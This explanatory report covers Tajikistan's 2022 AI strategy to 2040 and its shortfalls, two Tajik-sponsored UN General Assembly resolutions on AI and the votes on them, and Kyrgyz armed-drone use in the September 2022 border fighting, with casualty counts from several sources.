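# Tajikistan since 2022: its AI strategy to 2040, its UN diplomacy on AI, and military drones

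## What does Tajikistan's AI strategy to 2040 promise, and what has been done?

Tajikistan is a landlocked, mountainous country of 144,100 square kilometres in Central Asia, with its capital at Dushanbe, according to OpenFactBook's *Tajikistan*. The World Bank put its population at 10.6 million in 2024 and its gross domestic product (GDP) at $14.2 billion, or about $1,340 per person. Qarayev's *Tajikistan Ranks Last in Central Asia for GDP Per Capita* (2026) uses International Monetary Fund data and gives $1,430 per person for 2025, the lowest in the region, with a forecast of $1,800 for 2026. Money that migrant workers send home drives much of the economic growth. President Emomali Rahmon has led the country since the early 1990s, and watchdog groups rate its political system among the most repressive in the world, according to Eurasianet's *Tajikistan looks to coordinate AI development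 with Central Asian neighbours* (2025).

The Tajik government approved a Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence for the period up to 2040 (the Strategy) on 30 September 2022. The date comes from an account of the policy by the University of Innovation and Digital Technologies of Tajikistan. Two weeks before the approval, Tajik and Kyrgyz forces had fought for four days. Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan, its northern neighbour, had never agreed on the full course of their border.

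### Earlier digital plans

The Strategy followed a decade of plans to digitise the state and the economy. The government approved a concept for electronic government in 2011. It approved the digital economy concept by decree No. 642 of 30 December 2019, published in English as the Government of Tajikistan's *Digital Economy in Tajikistan* (2019). Officials were worried about the country's low international digital rankings. The concept called for an analysis of the reasons and measures to catch up, and poor internet access was a major obstacle, according to Asia-Plus' *Tajik authorities realize that poor internet access affects creation of digital infrastructure* (2020). A medium-term programme for 2021–2025 set a schedule for carrying out the concept. The Ministry of Transport of Tajikistan dates that programme to 26 October 2021, eleven months before the Strategy.

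The Strategy treats AI as one branch of this digitalisation. For example, it expects the computers and online records introduced in schools under the 2021–2025 programme to later allow for the use of AI. Its broader stated purpose is "accelerated industrialization", the fourth of the government's national strategic goals.

Tajik officials regularly call the Strategy the first of its kind in Central Asia. The dates support this if only dedicated national AI strategies are counted. Kazakhstan's government approved its AI development concept in July 2024, and its current plan, set out in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Government approves Action Plan to implement Digital Qazaqstan National Strategy through 2029*, came later. Uzbekistan's strategy to 2030 dates from 14 October 2024, according to the text on Lex.uz (2024), the Uzbek legal database. Tajik state media have kept repeating the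 claim. When the Strategy was three and a half years old, an official presented it to ministers of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian political and security bloc. The state news agency Khovar's headline, *Tajikistan Adopts AI Development Strategy Through 2040, Proposes SCO Cooperation* (2026), reads as if the government had just approved it.

### What the text contains

The English version of the Government of Tajikistan's *Strategy for the development of artificial intelligence in the Republic of Tajikistan* is an unofficial machine translation. It has "logarithms" at one point where the drafters must have meant "algorithms", so its exact wording deserves little weight. Even allowing for translation errors, the strategy defines AI broadly, as a system or computer equipment able to simulate human intellectual and analytical abilities in order to perform certain tasks. The definition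 does not require the system to learn from data or act with any independence, so a bank's scoring formula could qualify as easily as a chatbot.

The strategy acknowledges that practical experience with AI was very limited in 2022 and that the legal, institutional and staffing base was inadequate. Its main evidence of progress was a laboratory that opened in November 2019 with support from the Islamic Development Bank and had trained more than 100 specialists. By 2022 there were two privately funded laboratories, one in Dushanbe and one in the northern city of Khujand.

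The drafters' main example was credit scoring. Lenders in 16 cities and districts had used AI software to issue microloans worth more than 50 million somoni (roughly $5 million), of which 0.3 percent had become problem loans. The developers had built the software from a record of one million loans issued over ten years, and the drafters expected it to cut problem loans across the banking system by 19 percent. These figures are hard to judge because the Strategy gives no problem-loan rate for similar borrowers assessed by loan officers. It also does not state how long the loans had been running, and new loans have seldom had time to go bad. On its undated website, the AI Council of Tajikistan, a body attached to the industry ministry, gives the sum as $50 million, with under 1 percent of the portfolio more than 30 days overdue. Lending may have grown tenfold between the two statements, or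 someone may have mixed up the currencies.

Four fields of application take up most of the document.

| Field | What the government counted in 2021–2022 | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 600 traffic cameras in Dushanbe, covering 30–35 percent of city roads; 855 cameras for monitoring people's movement; about 267,000 smart electricity meters in Dushanbe and Khujand | More than 40 AI programs; electronic billing in every city; more surveillance cameras, with AI in them |
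| Education | AI courses at a few institutions; an online school-record system in 50 Dushanbe schools, with smart cameras at the entrances | AI departments and faculties in seven universities and three full laboratories by 2026; 5,000 specialists by 2040; AI clubs in five cities |
| E-government | One network linking 48 state bodies | Centralised online services with AI elements; an open-data portal; an AI-based centre for monitoring state plans |
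| Industry | 2,386 enterprises, more than 1,000 of them with equipment modern enough for AI | AI in production, better goods, lower carbon emissions (no figures) |

Little in the middle column is AI. The drafters present smart meters and school records as sources of data that AI could use one day, and they describe the cameras as groundwork for AI surveillance.

The strategy has no chapter on defence, although it lists state security among its priorities. Rahmon has said elsewhere that the armed forces and police must master AI, as Sabirova (2025) reports in *Code of the Steppe*, written for the Caspian Policy Center, a Washington think tank. The drafters list threats to the industry, such as foreign competition and the loss of specialists, but no dangers from the technology itself. Sherali Kabir, the minister of industry and new technologies, similarly told journalists in February 2026 that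 AI cannot escape human control because it depends on electricity and servers that people hold (Rozanskij, 2026, *Tajikistan debates AI*). His answer does not address what the people who hold the servers and the cameras may do with them.

The strategy sets out six stages over 18 years. The first two cover laws, institutions, infrastructure and training. In the third and fourth, the country is to import technology and spread it through public services, banking and industry. In the last two, AI is to run equipment without human labour. The first stage covers 2023–2025. Six stages of that length would end in 2040, and the first two would be finished by the end of 2028.

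The funding clause lists the state budget, development partners and private investors as sources, but gives no sum. The government is to estimate costs stage by stage and fill any gap with private investment. The monitoring clause allows officials to remove unfunded measures from the action plan, so the plan could be completed without carrying out everything originally in it.

### Five percent of GDP

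The strategy's main target is to raise income from the introduction of AI to 5 percent of GDP by 2040. Based on the World Bank's GDP figure for 2024, that is $710 million a year. Multiplying the IMF's income per head for 2025 by the 2024 population gives a GDP of about $15.2 billion and a target of about $760 million; using the forecast for 2026 raises the target to about $950 million. If GDP kept growing at 7.1 percent a year, the average the World Bank reports for the past decade, it would triple between 2024 and 2040, and the target would be about $2.1 billion in 2024 dollars.

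The Strategy contains no rule for counting such income, and the choice of rule could change the result many times over. Suppose a bank uses scoring software to approve a $1,000 loan, pays the software company $5 and earns $200 in interest. A strict count of the AI industry's income would include only the $5. A looser count of income that AI helped to produce might also include some or all of the $200. The $1,000 is not income, but loan volume is the figure Tajik officials publish most often.

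The target has been restated in different ways. The AI Council refers to GDP derived from "AI-related economic activities", which would fit the looser count. Xinhua's *Tajikistan hosts international conference on AI* (2026), relaying Khovar, refers to the AI industry's contribution to GDP, which is much harder to reach. The Strategy states that all its targets are measurable, but elsewhere lists choosing statistical indicators for AI as work still to be done. It also does not explain the choice of 5 percent. An earlier passage cites unnamed economists who believe developing countries can gain 5 to 15 percent from AI, so the target may be the bottom of that range.

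The independent Tajik outlet Asia-Plus also reports an interim goal of 1 percent of GDP by 2026, which it attributes to Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, in *Tajikistan sets ambitious goal that 5% of its GDP will come from …*. That would be $142 million on 2024 GDP. The interim goal does not appear in the Strategy's chapters. At the August 2024 news conference Asia-Plus was covering, Kabir and the AI Council's chairman, Azizjon Azimi, reported loans, investment and graduates, but no share of GDP. The organisers of a conference in Dushanbe on 30 and 31 October 2026, which drew some 200 people from more than 20 countries, again put forward the goal for 2040, according to Xinhua, which gives no current figure.

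Azimi's firm, the credit-scoring business zypl.ai, raised $5.5 million in March 2026 at a valuation of $80 million, according to a press release carried by Wamda, a Middle Eastern start-up news site (*zypl.ai closes $5.5 million bridge round at $80 million valuation*, 2026). It is the best-known company in the Tajik AI sector. Its valuation reflects all the future profits investors expect, not one year's income, yet it is little more than half of the interim goal for a single year. Wamda now describes zypl.ai as based in the United Arab Emirates. Because GDP measures production inside a country, the pay of the company's engineers in Dushanbe counts towards the target, but value that it creates in the Emirates does not.

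### Who is responsible

According to the 2022 strategy, no single state body was in charge of AI. The strategy called for an AI council, set up by government resolution, and special units within ministries. It assigned monitoring to the Ministry of Economic Development and Trade. Several bodies now share responsibility for AI.

The AI Council calls itself a public body under the Ministry of Industry and New Technologies, with the task of carrying out the Strategy. Its members are leading local companies. Kabir is honorary chair, and the chair is Azimi, founder of the country's main AI vendor, zypl.ai. The council and the company are also partners in Project Soro, a plan to bring AI into schools. Both signed its letter of intent in October 2025 with UNICEF, the UN children's fund (UNICEF, *Tajikistan launches “Project Soro”*, 2025). Under the plan, zypl.ai supplies and trains the Tajik-language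 model, SoroLLM, and the council sets the standards that apply to it. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a country with few AI specialists, but it leaves the council poorly placed to judge zypl.ai's model.

A second centre of authority is the Agency for Innovation and Digital Technologies, which answers to the president. Rahmon ordered its creation in January 2021 to strengthen the institutions of the digital economy, according to the state agency Khovar's *An Agency for Innovation and Digital Technologies To Be Created in Tajikistan* (2021). In August 2025 the Agency for Innovation set up an Interdepartmental Commission for the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence to coordinate national policy and help carry out the Strategy, according to Khovar's *Tajikistan aims to create Regional Center for Artificial Intelligence of Central Asian Countries* (2025). The commission, set up in the last months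 of the Strategy's first stage, is the closest match to the coordinating body the drafters wanted.

Four months later Rahmon announced another institution, a National Corporation for Artificial Intelligence. Eurasianet reports that the corporation may draw up a 15-year development plan for the sector, which would run to 2040, as the Strategy already does. The University of Innovation and Digital Technologies describes the corporation only as a proposal.

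The government has made more visible progress with technology parks, which were to receive tax and customs relief under the Strategy. In April 2026 the Agency's director, Khurshed Mirzo, said that IT Park Dushanbe was offering start-ups this relief, along with premises and training. The status of a separate AI park, Area AI, is less clear. Sabirova writes that Rahmon inaugurated it in June 2025 and that a local company, darya.ai, built it for work on language models and high-performance computing. UNICEF still called Area AI "planned" four months later, so Rahmon may have opened only a first building.

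### zypl.ai and its patent application

The company's main technical product is zGAN, a program that generates synthetic data. The name suggests a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network generates records, another is trained to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. zGAN is meant to generate rare cases. A bank's files contain few borrowers from a currency collapse or a sudden recession, so a scoring model trained on them may fail when one occurs. The developers add artificial borrowers with extreme values to the training data, hoping the model will hold up better, but this is hard to check before a real shock.

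Kabir announced on 1 August 2024 that the patent process for zGAN had begun and said a first AI patent would be a milestone for the country. In a March 2026 press release, the company called zGAN proprietary and mentioned two research papers, but no patent.

Sales have gone better. Azimi reported in 2024 that more than 30 banks in over 10 countries were using the algorithm and that zypl.ai had automated more than $200 million in loans. By March 2026 the company reported having over 60 financial institutions as customers in 20 markets. These figures all come from the company or from its founder in his role as council chairman. Outside investors presumably looked at the accounts, which gives the figures some independent support.

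### The promises with dates

The Strategy calls for AI departments and faculties in seven universities by 2026. One institution taught the specialty in 2022 and four more were about to start, which matches the AI Council's count of five universities in 2023. The largest step since then is the University of Innovation and Digital Technologies, which the government created in May 2025 in the southern city of Kulob. It has about 2,500 students, 497 of them in fields related to innovation and AI, and new degrees in machine learning and in AI for medicine. But the government formed it from an existing institute in Kulob that the Strategy already listed as having an AI faculty, so although it adds students, the total on the published numbers is still five universities. The goal of three laboratories is closer to being met, since there were two in 2022 and the darya.ai site could reasonably count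 as the third.

The target of 5,000 specialists by 2040 looks attainable in numerical terms. The AI Academy, the training programme behind most of the official figures, had produced more than 300 specialists by August 2024 and more than 700 by October 2025. At that pace, about 340 a year, it would pass 5,000 in 2038 even without the universities. But meeting the target depends largely on who counts as a specialist. The Strategy specifies highly qualified people, such as data analysts and machine-learning engineers. In June 2024 Kabir credited an AI academy at Alif Bank, a Tajik lender, with over 7,000 graduates, more than twenty times the figure Azimi gave two months later. Kabir may have been counting everyone who took a short course.

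In schools, the drafters asked only for an AI module within computing lessons for older pupils, but under Project Soro "Introduction to Artificial Intelligence" is to be compulsory in every school by 2027, with 4,000 schools and 2 million pupils taking part. In July 2026 the education ministry and zypl.ai were still agreeing to work together on curricula and teaching materials, according to *В школах Таджикистана планируют изучать основы искусственного интеллекта* (2026) from the Dushanbe news agency Avesta.tj. That leaves very little time to write a course and train teachers for the whole country.

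The AI law was first on the list of legal measures. Khovar's reports on the Strategy in August 2025 and April 2026 mention no such law, finished or in draft, and at the April meeting Mirzo proposed a coordinated legal framework among the bloc's members. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan adopted their strategies later but have moved faster on legislation. Kazakhstan's president has signed an AI law, according to Asia-Plus' *Kazakh leader signs landmark AI law and expands digital asset regulations*, and Uzbekistan's signed a package of amendments on AI in January 2026, according to Dunyo's *Uzbekistan Enacts Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

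The action plan for the first stage expired at the end of 2025. The same two Khovar reports contain no evaluation of that plan and no new plan to replace it. However, the government has approved a new digital economy programme for 2026–2030, which has AI among its headings and which the Agency will oversee. The second stage of the Strategy may be going ahead under that programme instead of its own action plan.

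### The weaknesses the government listed

Emigration comes first in the Strategy's lists of weaknesses and threats, and low pay for government IT staff makes it worse. The economy still depends on migrants' remittances, to which the World Bank attributes the 8.4 percent growth of 2024. Most migrants are not programmers, and zypl.ai's move shows that a company can move its base abroad and still employ engineers at home. Even so, the Strategy sets a target for training specialists but none for keeping them in the country. One of its measures is to train people for outsourced work with foreign companies, which could keep some of them there.

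The drafters also listed limited internet access and high internet prices as problems. A communications strategy approved in May 2026 starts from the same problems. Its aims include lower tariffs and telephone and internet service in every settlement of more than 700 people, according to Asia-Plus' *In Tajikistan, the Strategy for the Development of the Communication Sector until 2040*. Sabirova adds that the country relies heavily on limited mobile networks and that all telephone and internet traffic runs through a state-controlled centre, often inefficiently. Electricity may be the harder constraint for data centres, though the drafters did not list it. Tajikistan's power comes largely from rivers that run low in winter, when shortages are common.

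The new plans include total costs, of which the state expects to pay little. The first stage of the communications strategy is expected to cost 6.6 billion somoni, with 89.7 percent coming from private investors and 0.7 percent, about 46 million somoni, from the state budget. The digital economy programme for 2026–2030 is expected to cost about 2.37 billion somoni, with foreign partners providing the largest share, according to Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan begins implementation of an ambitious program for the digitalization of the economy*. The programme's drafters cite low digital literacy, scarce investment and poor coordination between agencies, much the same complaints as in 2022.

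An IMF index of AI readiness ranked Tajikistan 123rd of 174 countries, behind Kazakhstan (48th) and Kyrgyzstan (99th) but ahead of Uzbekistan (131st), according to Asia-Plus' *Tajikistan Surpasses Uzbekistan in Global AI Readiness Ranking*. Uzbekistan's strategy nevertheless aims for $1.5 billion in AI products and services by 2030, about twice the current value of Tajikistan's target of 5 percent of GDP by 2040.

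## What has Tajikistan obtained at the United Nations on AI?

Tajikistan has obtained two resolutions on AI from the UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a seat. In July 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and development in Central Asia, and in August 2026 it created an annual international day for safe AI. General Assembly resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations and do not bind states. The 2025 resolution provides no money and creates no institution. Tajikistan has mainly gained recognition, including a UN document that commends its Strategy.

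### The 2025 resolution

Rahmon proposed the resolution in his speech to the Assembly on 24 September 2024, according to Khovar's *UN General Assembly Adopts Historic Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Initiated by Tajikistan* (2025). The draft, A/79/L.94, is dated 11 June 2025. All five Central Asian states (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan) sponsored it, less than three years after Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan had fought each other. On 25 July 2025 the Assembly adopted the text without a vote, meaning that no state asked for a recorded one. It became resolution 79/322, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's list of votes, *UN General Assembly, 79th session* (2025).

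The UN General Assembly draft *Role of artificial intelligence in creating new opportunities for sustainable development* (2025) mentions an initiative of each of its sponsors. The preamble commends the AI strategies of Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, and the technology hubs of Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The draft also mentions a conference on AI in education that Turkmenistan was about to host. The praise for the Tajik Strategy therefore comes from a text that Tajikistan sponsored, and other states left it in.

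After the preamble come seven operative paragraphs, each built on a verb that shows how far the Assembly was willing to go.

| Paragraph | Verb | Addressed to | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encourages | All member states, developed countries above all | More cooperation on AI training, research and technology transfer |
| 2 | Encourages | Central Asian countries | Ways to support responsible AI and to measure its effect on development |
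| 3 | Encourages; notes | No named body | Encourages partnerships on training and on access to open models, data and computing power; notes the initiative for a regional AI centre in Dushanbe |
| 4 | Notes | No named body | Self-regulatory measures on AI in Central Asia |
| 5 | Invites | UN agencies, programmes and funds | Help with designing training programmes and with partnerships to raise money |
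| 6 | Supports | The UN | Its central role in international development cooperation |
| 7 | Calls upon | The UN system | More practical cooperation on AI capacity-building, partly through voluntary schemes |

"Encourages" and "invites" leave the addressee free to do nothing. "Calls upon" is the firmest verb here, but the Assembly addresses it to the UN's own organisations, not governments. "Notes" is the weakest, since in UN usage it records that something exists without approving or disapproving of it. Technology transfer is to take place "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner of a technology can refuse. Only the Central Asian governments have a task of their own, in paragraph 2.

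The resolution contains no deadline or request to report back to the Assembly, so it is hard to tell whether it has had any effect. If a UN agency runs an AI course in Dushanbe next year, it may be responding to paragraph 5 or doing what it would have done anyway.

### Objections from the United States and Argentina

The United States let the resolution pass but objected to two parts of it. According to the UN's meeting summary, *General Assembly Adopts Resolutions on UN Cooperation with Parliaments*, the American representative called the 2030 Agenda, the UN development plan adopted in 2015, incompatible with American sovereignty. The United States dissociated itself from the paragraph reaffirming the plan, formally recording that it does not accept the wording. It also opposed the AI centre in Dushanbe as duplicative and declined to support any related costs.

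The summary does not record what the centre would duplicate. One possibility is the UN Regional Centre for Sustainable Development Goals for Central Asia and Afghanistan, the subject of a resolution that the Assembly had adopted in March 2025. The United States' refusal to pay may matter more. The resolution does not ask any state to fund the centre, but if Tajikistan later seeks UN money for it, the United States, the largest contributor to the UN budget, has already objected on record.

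Little of this was aimed at Tajikistan in particular. At the same meeting, the United States voted against resolutions on cooperation with parliaments and on a culture of peace, and repeated its complaint about the 2030 Agenda. Argentina welcomed the Tajik text but dissociated itself from the Pact for the Future, adopted at a UN summit in September 2024, and repeated that the 2030 Agenda is not binding.

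### The regional AI centre

Tajik state media gave the centre a much larger place in the resolution than the text does. Khovar presented it as one of the "key mechanisms" that the resolution proposes, with the job of coordinating joint AI programmes across Central Asia. Its report listed five areas of work:

- joint education programmes and support for start-ups;
- shared research projects among universities and laboratories;
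- a common network of data centres;
- common principles for monitoring AI;
- global initiatives with international organisations.

The draft assigns the centre none of these tasks. It mentions the centre once, at the end of paragraph 3, where the Assembly "notes the initiative" and says the centre is to contribute to sustainable development in the region. Khovar also reported that the Assembly had adopted the resolution "unanimously". No state voted against it, but the United States had just spoken against the centre.

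The wording probably came from the foreign ministry. The Kyrgyz news agency AKIpress carried nearly the same sentences in *Resolution on AI use for sustainable development in Central Asia* (2025) and attributed them to the ministry. Readers in the region who saw only these reports would reasonably have concluded that the UN had endorsed the centre.

A month later, on 26 August 2025, the Assembly set up an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance by adopting terms of reference for them, according to the Swiss FDFA list. It has adopted no such document for the Dushanbe centre.

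In September 2025 Rahmon still described the centre as a future project, telling the Assembly that it would help Central Asian countries carry out joint AI projects, according to the United Nations' summary of his speech. Neither the summary, the draft resolution nor Khovar's report gives a site, budget, staff or partner organisation for the centre. When Tajikistan brought its next AI text to the Assembly in August 2026, its delegate did not mention the centre. Work may have begun since Rahmon's speech, but in these official statements the centre is only a proposal.

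Tajikistan's four neighbours accepted the idea enough to sponsor a text that mentions it. Shared data centres and common monitoring rules would require much more from them, including money and agreements among the five governments.

### Borrowings from American and Chinese texts

The Assembly had already adopted two broader AI resolutions when Rahmon made his proposal. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It passed without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July 2024, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024). Capacity-building means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment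 to use AI. China's ambassador called the American text "more general" and said his own focused on capacity-building, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The Chinese text had over 140 sponsors.

Tajikistan was not an original sponsor of either the American or the Chinese draft resolution on AI. The American draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, lists 55 sponsors, including Uzbekistan. The Chinese draft, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, lists 28, including Kazakhstan. Most sponsors of both texts joined after these lists came out, so Tajikistan may have done so too.

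The Tajik draft borrows from both the American and Chinese resolutions. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" was in the title of the American one. Whole passages match the Chinese one, which Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* reproduces. For example, both texts ask for knowledge-sharing, technology transfer and assistance for developing countries in line with their national needs, though the Tajik version inserts "including Central Asian countries". Diplomats often reuse wording that other states have already accepted because those states have less reason to object to it.

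The borrowing helps explain why the text passed so easily and why it adds little for countries outside the region. The Chinese resolution went further in one respect. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that the UN Secretary-General was to prepare a report on the difficulties developing countries face with AI. The Tajik draft contains no request for a report.

### An international day for safe AI

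On 31 August 2026 the Assembly adopted Tajikistan's other text, draft A/80/L.106. It makes 31 August the International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, starting in 2027. On that date in 1955, American scientists introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer research project at Dartmouth College. The Tajik foreign ministry gave this as the reason for choosing the date, according to News Central Asia, a regional news site.

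The text is close to the 2025 resolution. In the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, Tajikistan's delegate lists the same aims, such as training, open models and data, computing power and help for small businesses, this time for developing countries in general. The text adds the day itself and invites four UN bodies to support it: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries. Twenty-nine countries, none of them in the European Union, joined as sponsors after the draft came out. They included China, Russia, Uzbekistan and Pakistan.

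The draft had passed a "silence procedure", in which a text stands if no state objects by a deadline. Iran's delegate then complained that someone had changed the agreed reference to the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. The UN secretariat blamed an editing error and told the meeting that it had posted the corrected version.

In the recorded vote that followed, 144 states voted in favour, two voted against and three abstained. The United States voted against. Its representative objected to symbolic observances in general and told the Assembly that resolutions "should drive outcomes, not just fill calendars". The representative also said the new day would do nothing for economic growth and would undermine efforts to reform the UN. The presiding officer read out only the totals, and no speaker explained the other vote against or any of the abstentions.

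Some friendlier states also disliked adding another international day. Australia, also speaking for Canada and New Zealand, complained that the growing number of observances burdens the UN when money is short. Mexico voted in favour but would have preferred a text promoting existing work on ethical AI. Its delegate recalled that states had agreed to suspend consideration of new observances during the Assembly's next two sessions, the first of which opened in September 2026. The Assembly therefore approved Tajikistan's day in the last weeks before the pause. The Uzbek news site Kun.uz, in *BMT Bosh Assambleyasi uchta yangi xalqaro kunni eʼlon qildi*, put the number of international days at 111.

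Paraguay repeated that the 2030 Agenda is voluntary, and Argentina dissociated itself from three paragraphs of the preamble, again citing the Pact for the Future.

Accounts that follow the Tajik government's line leave out the opposition to the resolution. Xinhua, relaying the foreign ministry, reported the adoption but not the vote. International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* credits Rahmon's "consistent efforts" and also omits the vote. Two weeks later, Tajikistan presented the resolution at an Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe meeting in Prague, according to Khovar.

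The 144 to 2 vote showed wide support, but the text committed the states that voted for it to very little. A UN committee's vote on a draft on AI governance in November 2026 was closer, with 79 in favour, 57 against and 47 abstaining. The United States and the European Union objected to that draft, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

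The 2025 resolution covers only civilian AI. Its preamble limits it to capacity-building "in the non-military domain" and specifies that it "does not touch upon" the development or use of AI for military purposes. This allows states to support the resolution even if they disagree about weapons, but it also means the resolution offers no guidance on drones like those Kyrgyzstan used in the September 2022 fighting.

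The distinction is between military and non-military uses, so police use of AI would normally count as civilian, including much of the camera surveillance planned under the Strategy. On these uses, the UN General Assembly draft only expresses general support for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and, in its preamble, reaffirms earlier resolutions on privacy and human rights.

Leaving out military uses was already normal practice at the Assembly. The Chinese-led resolution does not address them either, as ASIL points out. The Assembly took up military AI as a separate subject only in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

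Tajikistan has voted in favour when the UN General Assembly has considered these questions separately. It supported *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), the Assembly's first resolution on that subject. It also supported two resolutions titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023 and 2024), which concern weapons that can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack.

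| Resolution | Date | For–against–abstaining | States against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, autonomous weapons | 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62, autonomous weapons | 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 79/239, military AI | 24 December 2024 | 159–2–5 | North Korea, Russia |

Tajikistan voted for all three resolutions, unlike Russia, its military ally, and Iran, which abstained each time. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan also voted in favour, while Turkmenistan did not vote. Tajikistan took little risk by joining majorities of more than 150 states, and none of the resolutions binds it. The United States supported all three, but in 2025 it joined Russia in opposing new resolutions on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

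Even a binding rule on autonomous weapons might not have covered the drones in the border fighting, because a remote crew flies Kyrgyzstan's Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish-made armed drone.

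## What did drones do in the border fighting with Kyrgyzstan?

Kyrgyz forces flew armed drones against Tajik forces in September 2022. One of the drones very probably dropped the bomb that killed at least 10 civilians in the square of Ovchi Kal'acha, a Tajik border town. The drones had little confirmed military effect, and there is no good evidence that Tajikistan flew any of its own during the fighting. Kyrgyz border officers piloted the drones remotely, and no public evidence suggests that software chose the targets.

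### Land, water and the clashes of April 2021

Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan share a border of about 970 kilometres. They had yet to demarcate almost half of it when fighting broke out in September 2022, according to RFE/RL's *Dozens Of Deaths Reported As Violence Erupts Along Kyrgyz-Tajik Border*. The worst disputes concern a stretch of roughly 110 kilometres in and around the fertile Fergana valley. Parts of this stretch run through villages where Kyrgyz and Tajik citizens live next door to each other. Rivers in the area supply the Kyrgyz town of Batken and irrigate large areas of Tajik farmland, so control of a few narrow points matters to both sides. Kyrgyz land also separates the Tajik district of Vorukh from the rest of Tajikistan.

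The clashes of April 2021 reportedly began over surveillance cameras that Tajik officials had installed at a water-intake station (Dialogue Earth, *Climate, nationalism, unresolved borders and the pandemic drove Kyrgyz-Tajik conflict*). Within two days the violence killed more than 50 people, most of them civilians, and about 58,000 fled or were evacuated (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

Armed drones probably played no part in the April 2021 fighting. openDemocracy's *What is happening on the Kyrgyz-Tajik border* (2021) lists submachine guns, machine guns, mortars and military helicopters. Kyrgyzstan's border guards received their first drones only that December. Someone may have flown a small camera drone during the fighting without witnesses noticing.

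### Kyrgyzstan's TB2s and Tajikistan's reported interest

Six months after the clashes, on 21 October 2021, Kyrgyzstan's security chief, Kamchybek Tashiev, announced that the country was buying Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones. Operators were already training in Turkey, according to Cranny-Evans's *Kyrgyzstan to acquire Bayraktar TB2 UAVs from Turkey*. The TB2 has a wingspan of 12 metres, can fly for many hours and carries the MAM-L, a small laser-guided bomb. Two days after the announcement, President Sadyr Japarov said Kyrgyzstan was not buying drones to go to war with anyone, according to Asia-Plus' *Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones enter service with Kyrgyzstan’s border troops* (2021).

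Japarov inspected the new drones on 18 December. TASS's *Kyrgyzstan says its border guards took delivery of Turkish-made Bayraktar drones* noted that his office did not say how many there were, but The Diplomat's *Kyrgyz Security Chief Flaunts Turkish Drone Connection* (2022) puts the number at three. Between April and July 2022, a hangar large enough for a TB2 went up at the Razzaqov airbase, near the Tajik border. 24.kg's *Sadyr Japarov opens base of UAVs of Border Service of SCNS* reports that he opened a drone base for the border service on 13 September, the day before the fighting began, and said its purpose was purely defensive. The timing looks suspicious but proves little, since a base is planned long before it opens.

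Turkish media reported in April 2022 that Tajikistan had bought the same drone. Kyrgyzstan's foreign minister, Jeenbek Kulubaev, told lawmakers on 27 April that the purchase was real. He said his government had raised its concerns with Turkey, which replied that this was just business (Daily Sabah's *Tajikistan mulled to buy Turkish drones amid border dispute with Kyrgyzstan*, 2022). Kyrgyzstan's security service then contradicted him, saying that, according to its information, Tajikistan had signed no contract with Baykar, the TB2's manufacturer, or any other Turkish drone maker (24.kg's *SCNS of Kyrgyzstan refutes acquisition of Bayraktar UAVs by Tajikistan*).

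Tajikistan never confirmed a purchase. Its defence minister, Sherali Mirzo, had signed a military cooperation agreement in Ankara that month and visited Baykar's facilities, so Tajikistan was probably interested in buying. But six months later The Diplomat found no sign of a completed deal. In May 2022 Iran announced its drone factory in Dushanbe instead.

### The September 2022 fighting and its toll

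The two sides exchanged fire near Vorukh on 14 September, and the fighting escalated sharply on 16 September. Tajikistan deployed its army and militias as well as border guards. Its forces overran several Kyrgyz villages and held them for less than 24 hours. The two presidents, both at a summit in Uzbekistan, agreed to a ceasefire on 16 September, but clashes continued through the next day. An estimated 130,000 people left their homes in Kyrgyzstan, but no figure exists for Tajikistan.

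The most detailed investigation is Human Rights Watch's *When We Moved, They Shot* (2023), which draws on 86 interviews, ten days of inspections on both sides of the border, satellite images and verified videos. It counts only civilians, while Al-Monitor's *Are Turkish drones complicating disputes in Central Asia?*, published soon after the fighting, gives national totals that do not separate civilians from soldiers.

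| Source of the count | Who it covers | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, own documentation | Civilians on both sides | At least 37 | 36 |
| Human Rights Watch, adding media reports and official lists | Civilians on both sides | Up to 51 | At least 121 |
| Kyrgyz government, letter of April 2023 | Kyrgyz civilians | 13 | 96 |
| Kyrgyz figures, autumn 2022 | All Kyrgyz dead and injured | 59 | 139 |
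| Tajik figures, autumn 2022 | All Tajik dead | 41 | Not given |

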